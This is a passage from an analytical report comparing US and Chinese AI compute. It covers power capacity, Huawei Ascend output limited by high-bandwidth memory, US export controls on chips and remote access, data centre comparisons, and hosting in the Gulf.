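| Capacity added in 2026 | 86 GW planned | About 270 GW by the end of October |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | About 4.4 trillion kWh | 10.6 trillion kWh |
| Data centre capacity at the end of 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW |

These capacity figures overstate how much new electricity either country gets. Batteries, which only store power, make up 28% of the American plan for 2026. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) found that solar and batteries led the list of American plants that opened in the first part of the year. About 80% of China's 2025 gain was wind and solar, which made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of the electricity (*China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025*, Xinhua, 2026). A Chinese wind or solar plant therefore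 produces about a sixth of its rated output on average, and the 434 GW added in 2025 would supply about 70 GW. That is still more than twice what all American data centres drew that year.

Chinese power stations are also running less, averaging 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of the drop comes from the growing share of wind and solar, but the drop also suggests that China has electricity to spare.

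OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its AI lead if this "electron gap" persists, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world. Both OpenAI and Musk's companies would benefit from faster approval of American power projects. So far, China has less data centre capacity than the United States despite its extra electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 sites and counts over 24 GW of capacity in China, less than half the American total. Earlier published estimates of the Chinese total differed by a factor of 15.

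### What Huawei can produce

Huawei designs about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. All Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits this output. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for this year's chips comes from.

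| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

An Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and a 950 as about half an H100e, so the chips with foreign HBM provide roughly 40% of Huawei's compute this year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimate is much less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and considers it speculative.

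Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculated how far Huawei would trail Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
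| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

The third row is the product of the first two. China's memory shortage eases considerably by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that Huawei still produces only about 1 million H100e, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Processors are not the main limit in these years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

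Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

### Why Huawei's chips will stay behind

The best machines for printing circuits use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export controls keep them out of China, so the chipmaker SMIC must print each layer in several passes with older machines. Its transistors are about half as densely packed as those of Taiwan's TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030.

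Huawei's latest chip, the 950, scores lower than the older 910C on the H100e measure. The 950 has smaller dies, probably because Huawei now relies on SMIC, where large dies often come out defective. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI rates the 950 on 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) and the 910C, which has no built-in FP8 support, on 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach 17.5-fold in 2027.

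Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. Huawei reports that the method raised transistor density by 54% in a 2026 phone chip, but it doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack because the chance of a defect grows with area. If 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, the working share of 800-square-millimetre dies at the same defect rate is:

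0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

A stack needs two working dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but fewer than 2% of the large ones. The 950's dies measure about 400 square millimetres, so by the same formula about one stack in eight would work. Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

### Whether many weaker chips can make up the difference

Some analysts think comparing individual chips makes Huawei look weaker than it is. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's standard rack has 72 chips, each about three times as fast as a 910C, so Huawei's system does almost twice as much arithmetic per second. Huawei planned to ship a version with 8,192 chips in late 2026. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that networking, shared memory and software could turn the chips China can make into a competitive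 system.

Larger systems let a developer train models that a smaller group of weak chips could not handle. But Huawei cannot connect thousands of chips to one another at full speed. Distant chips share slower links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to check this.

The software for Chinese AI chips is improving from a low base. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs. But 50,000 chips as fast as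 Huawei's 910C would equal only 38,000 H100e.

Epoch AI thinks the chip shortage could speed up this improvement, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults and help Huawei fix them. Huawei also does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Its output from Chinese HBM would then be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%.

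The systems argument is strongest for a single project that can gather many chips in one place, and weaker for a country's total compute, because linking chips doesn't produce more of them. Better software could double what each chip achieves and still leave Huawei far behind. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips had been catching up on paper since 2017 but expected manufacturing and software to hold China back. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030, even after the company brought forward parts of its roadmap in September.

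### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2, in the United States, has about 14 times as much compute.

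Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus's IT power at 170 MW, so it gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt. Colossus 2 gets roughly 1,200, based on the 946 MW it had in June. To match it, a site like Horinger would need:

14 × 170 MW ≈ 2.4 GW of IT power

With cooling and losses, that would be about 3.3 GW. China could supply this easily, since the wind and solar plants it added in 2025 alone produce about 20 times as much on average. The problem is chips, since matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.1 million H100e, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. SpaceX has also expanded the site since June.

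Plentiful power hasn't made Horinger quick to build either. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the campus reached 170 MW almost three years later. Colossus 2 took under 16 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. It also assumes that about a quarter of the rack space stays empty, based on the reported occupancy of data centres in the area.

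### The compute China gets from abroad

Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign chips, which they have bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. The smuggled chips alone may provide more compute than the chips Huawei makes in a year. More than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to SemiAnalysis data cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that figure is IT power, it corresponds to 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on the mix of older and newer chips.

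| Source | Amount (million H100e) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 0.88 | 2026 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.0–1.8 | Total so far |
| Nvidia H20s bought legally | 0.22 | Until April 2025 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.0 | 2026 |

The H20 figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of these chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export limits, so the chip computes slowly, but it has fast memory and may run trained models better than an H100. ServerNews reports the estimate for rented compute and a forecast that it would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

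Huawei's total sales should reach about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2026. Adding the other three sources brings China's total to roughly 4 to 5 million, less than a tenth of the 52 million that chipmakers worldwide may have sold by then. This excludes older Nvidia chips and other Chinese designs, but adding 2 million for them would still put China's share below 13%.

### Export rules and the argument over them

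American rules now cover both the sale and the remote use of chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced AI chips, wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether Chinese firms had previously been able to buy the chips without one.

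A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at one site or across linked sites.
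- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a licence unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

The rule also formally cancels most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule's effect as much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres in other countries.

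AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 5 December. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models abroad. If the rule ended all large rentals, China would lose access to about as much compute as its own designers produce in a year, and the forecast of 2.8 million H100e would be far too high. But renters may find ways around the rule, as buyers of smuggled chips have done.

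American policy could still change. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over foreign sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip that counts as one H100e. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

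Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the United States needs to keep exporting chips to maintain its lead in AI. Chinese developers with Nvidia chips have less reason to improve Huawei's software, which supports his argument. Nvidia would also earn billions of dollars from the sales.

At present, though, exporting Nvidia chips to China would take few customers from Huawei. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. As long as memory limits Huawei's production, imported chips would mostly add to China's total supply. The case for exports would be stronger if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, because competition from Nvidia could then reduce Huawei's revenue and slow its development.

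### How long the American lead could last

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, makes the case for an American lead. The project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies, and export controls raised their costs by about 60%. The estimates cited earlier in this report suggest that China's share is now below 15%.

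China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips. The AI Futures Project imagines a national project with two-thirds of China's compute, or 10% of the world's, competing with an American company that has 15–20%. If China has 8% of the world's compute, the same policy would give the project about 5%. Some of China's compute is also in other countries, where the Chinese government could not easily take it over.

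The AI Futures Project expects this lead to matter most in 2027 and 2028, when AI takes over AI research in its scenario. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if that happened in the 2030s instead. By then, China might be making its own chips in large numbers, although strict equipment controls could delay this until the late 2030s. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* who defends the *AI 2027* forecast sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030, partly because it might have mastered EUV lithography by then.

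A lot would have to go right for China to catch up. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers expand so quickly that Huawei goes from about 1 million H100e in 2028 to 12–18 million in 2030, or almost fourfold growth each year. The table shows roughly when Huawei would pass Nvidia if this pace continued, given Nvidia's projected 100 million H100e in 2028.

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | First year in which Huawei makes more compute |
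|---|---|
| 2.1-fold, as projected for 2026–2028 | 2036 |
| 1.7-fold, if wafer supply tightens as Dean expects | 2034 |
| None | 2032 |

These are the earliest plausible dates, because quadrupling output for so long would require far more factories and better equipment. They also compare only yearly production, so China would need longer to match the American stock of chips. Even so, the four-year range shows why American electricity supply matters. If data centres could not power new chips, Nvidia's customers would eventually order fewer, and a long power shortage would help China much more than any improvement Huawei has announced.

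The American lead is therefore durable by this report's test for the next few years. China has the money to respond, but it cannot buy EUV machines, and developing its own will probably take until after 2030. China's lead in power is less durable on its own, because electricity provides no compute without chips. That lead would become very valuable if China could get enough advanced chips while American grid connections still took years.

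### The Gulf and other host countries

American companies can avoid some of the delays at home by putting chips in countries with spare power. The Gulf states are attractive because they have cheap energy and ample money to invest. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. If completed, it will be several times the size of any AI data centre now operating.

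When one country owns the chips and another supplies the power, the owner decides who may use the chips, but the host government can cut off the electricity, change the law or seize the building. The United States can also refuse to license the next shipment. The November rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries including the Gulf states.

The power to refuse new chips is probably the strongest in the long run. A host that seized a data centre would get working computers, but they would be outdated in about four years, and it would struggle to replace them. In a crisis, the host's control over the building could matter more, because if it shut the computers down, new licences would not turn them back on. An American company with a large share of its compute in one foreign country would be exposed to that risk.

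The November rule applies the same threat of withholding chips to companies that rent to Chinese developers. A data centre operator in Malaysia can keep its existing chips running, but it may not be able to buy more if it continues to serve a large Chinese customer without a licence. The exemption for American companies also gives them an advantage over local operators in Malaysia and the other four countries.

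A Gulf state could gain a lasting advantage as a host for data centers, since few countries can both supply several gigawatts of power and pay for the buildings. It would gain much less control over AI compute unless it also had a dependable supply of chips. Counting compute by location would therefore overstate the Gulf's position, though a count by owner would not show the risk American companies take by building there.

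### Signals of a shift

Chinese HBM output is the best early signal, because Huawei's production depends on it and memory factories take years to build. CXMT would be on schedule if it used about 55,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2027. The number of working stacks matters as much as the number of wafers. For chip stacking, sales of bonding machines are an early clue. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

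If Huawei started selling large numbers of AI chips abroad again, that would suggest it had more than enough for its customers at home, although the Chinese government might also support exports for political reasons. Large legal sales of Nvidia chips to China would narrow the gap sooner than anything Huawei is likely to do.

Rental prices in China could show how severe its chip shortage is. If an H100 cost much more to rent there than in the United States, chips would probably be scarcer in China. A shrinking difference could mean that more chips were arriving or that demand was falling. The price per H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips, relative to Nvidia's, would be a useful test of Huawei's software, because customers would pay more for Ascend chips as they became easier to use.

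Idle data centres are harder to interpret. Everlyn and colleagues dispute the common belief that much of China's capacity stands empty, and where halls are empty, their owners may lack either chips or customers. High rents would point to a chip shortage, and low rents to weak demand. If China's empty halls began filling with chips while American chips sat in warehouses waiting for power, the balance would be shifting towards China.
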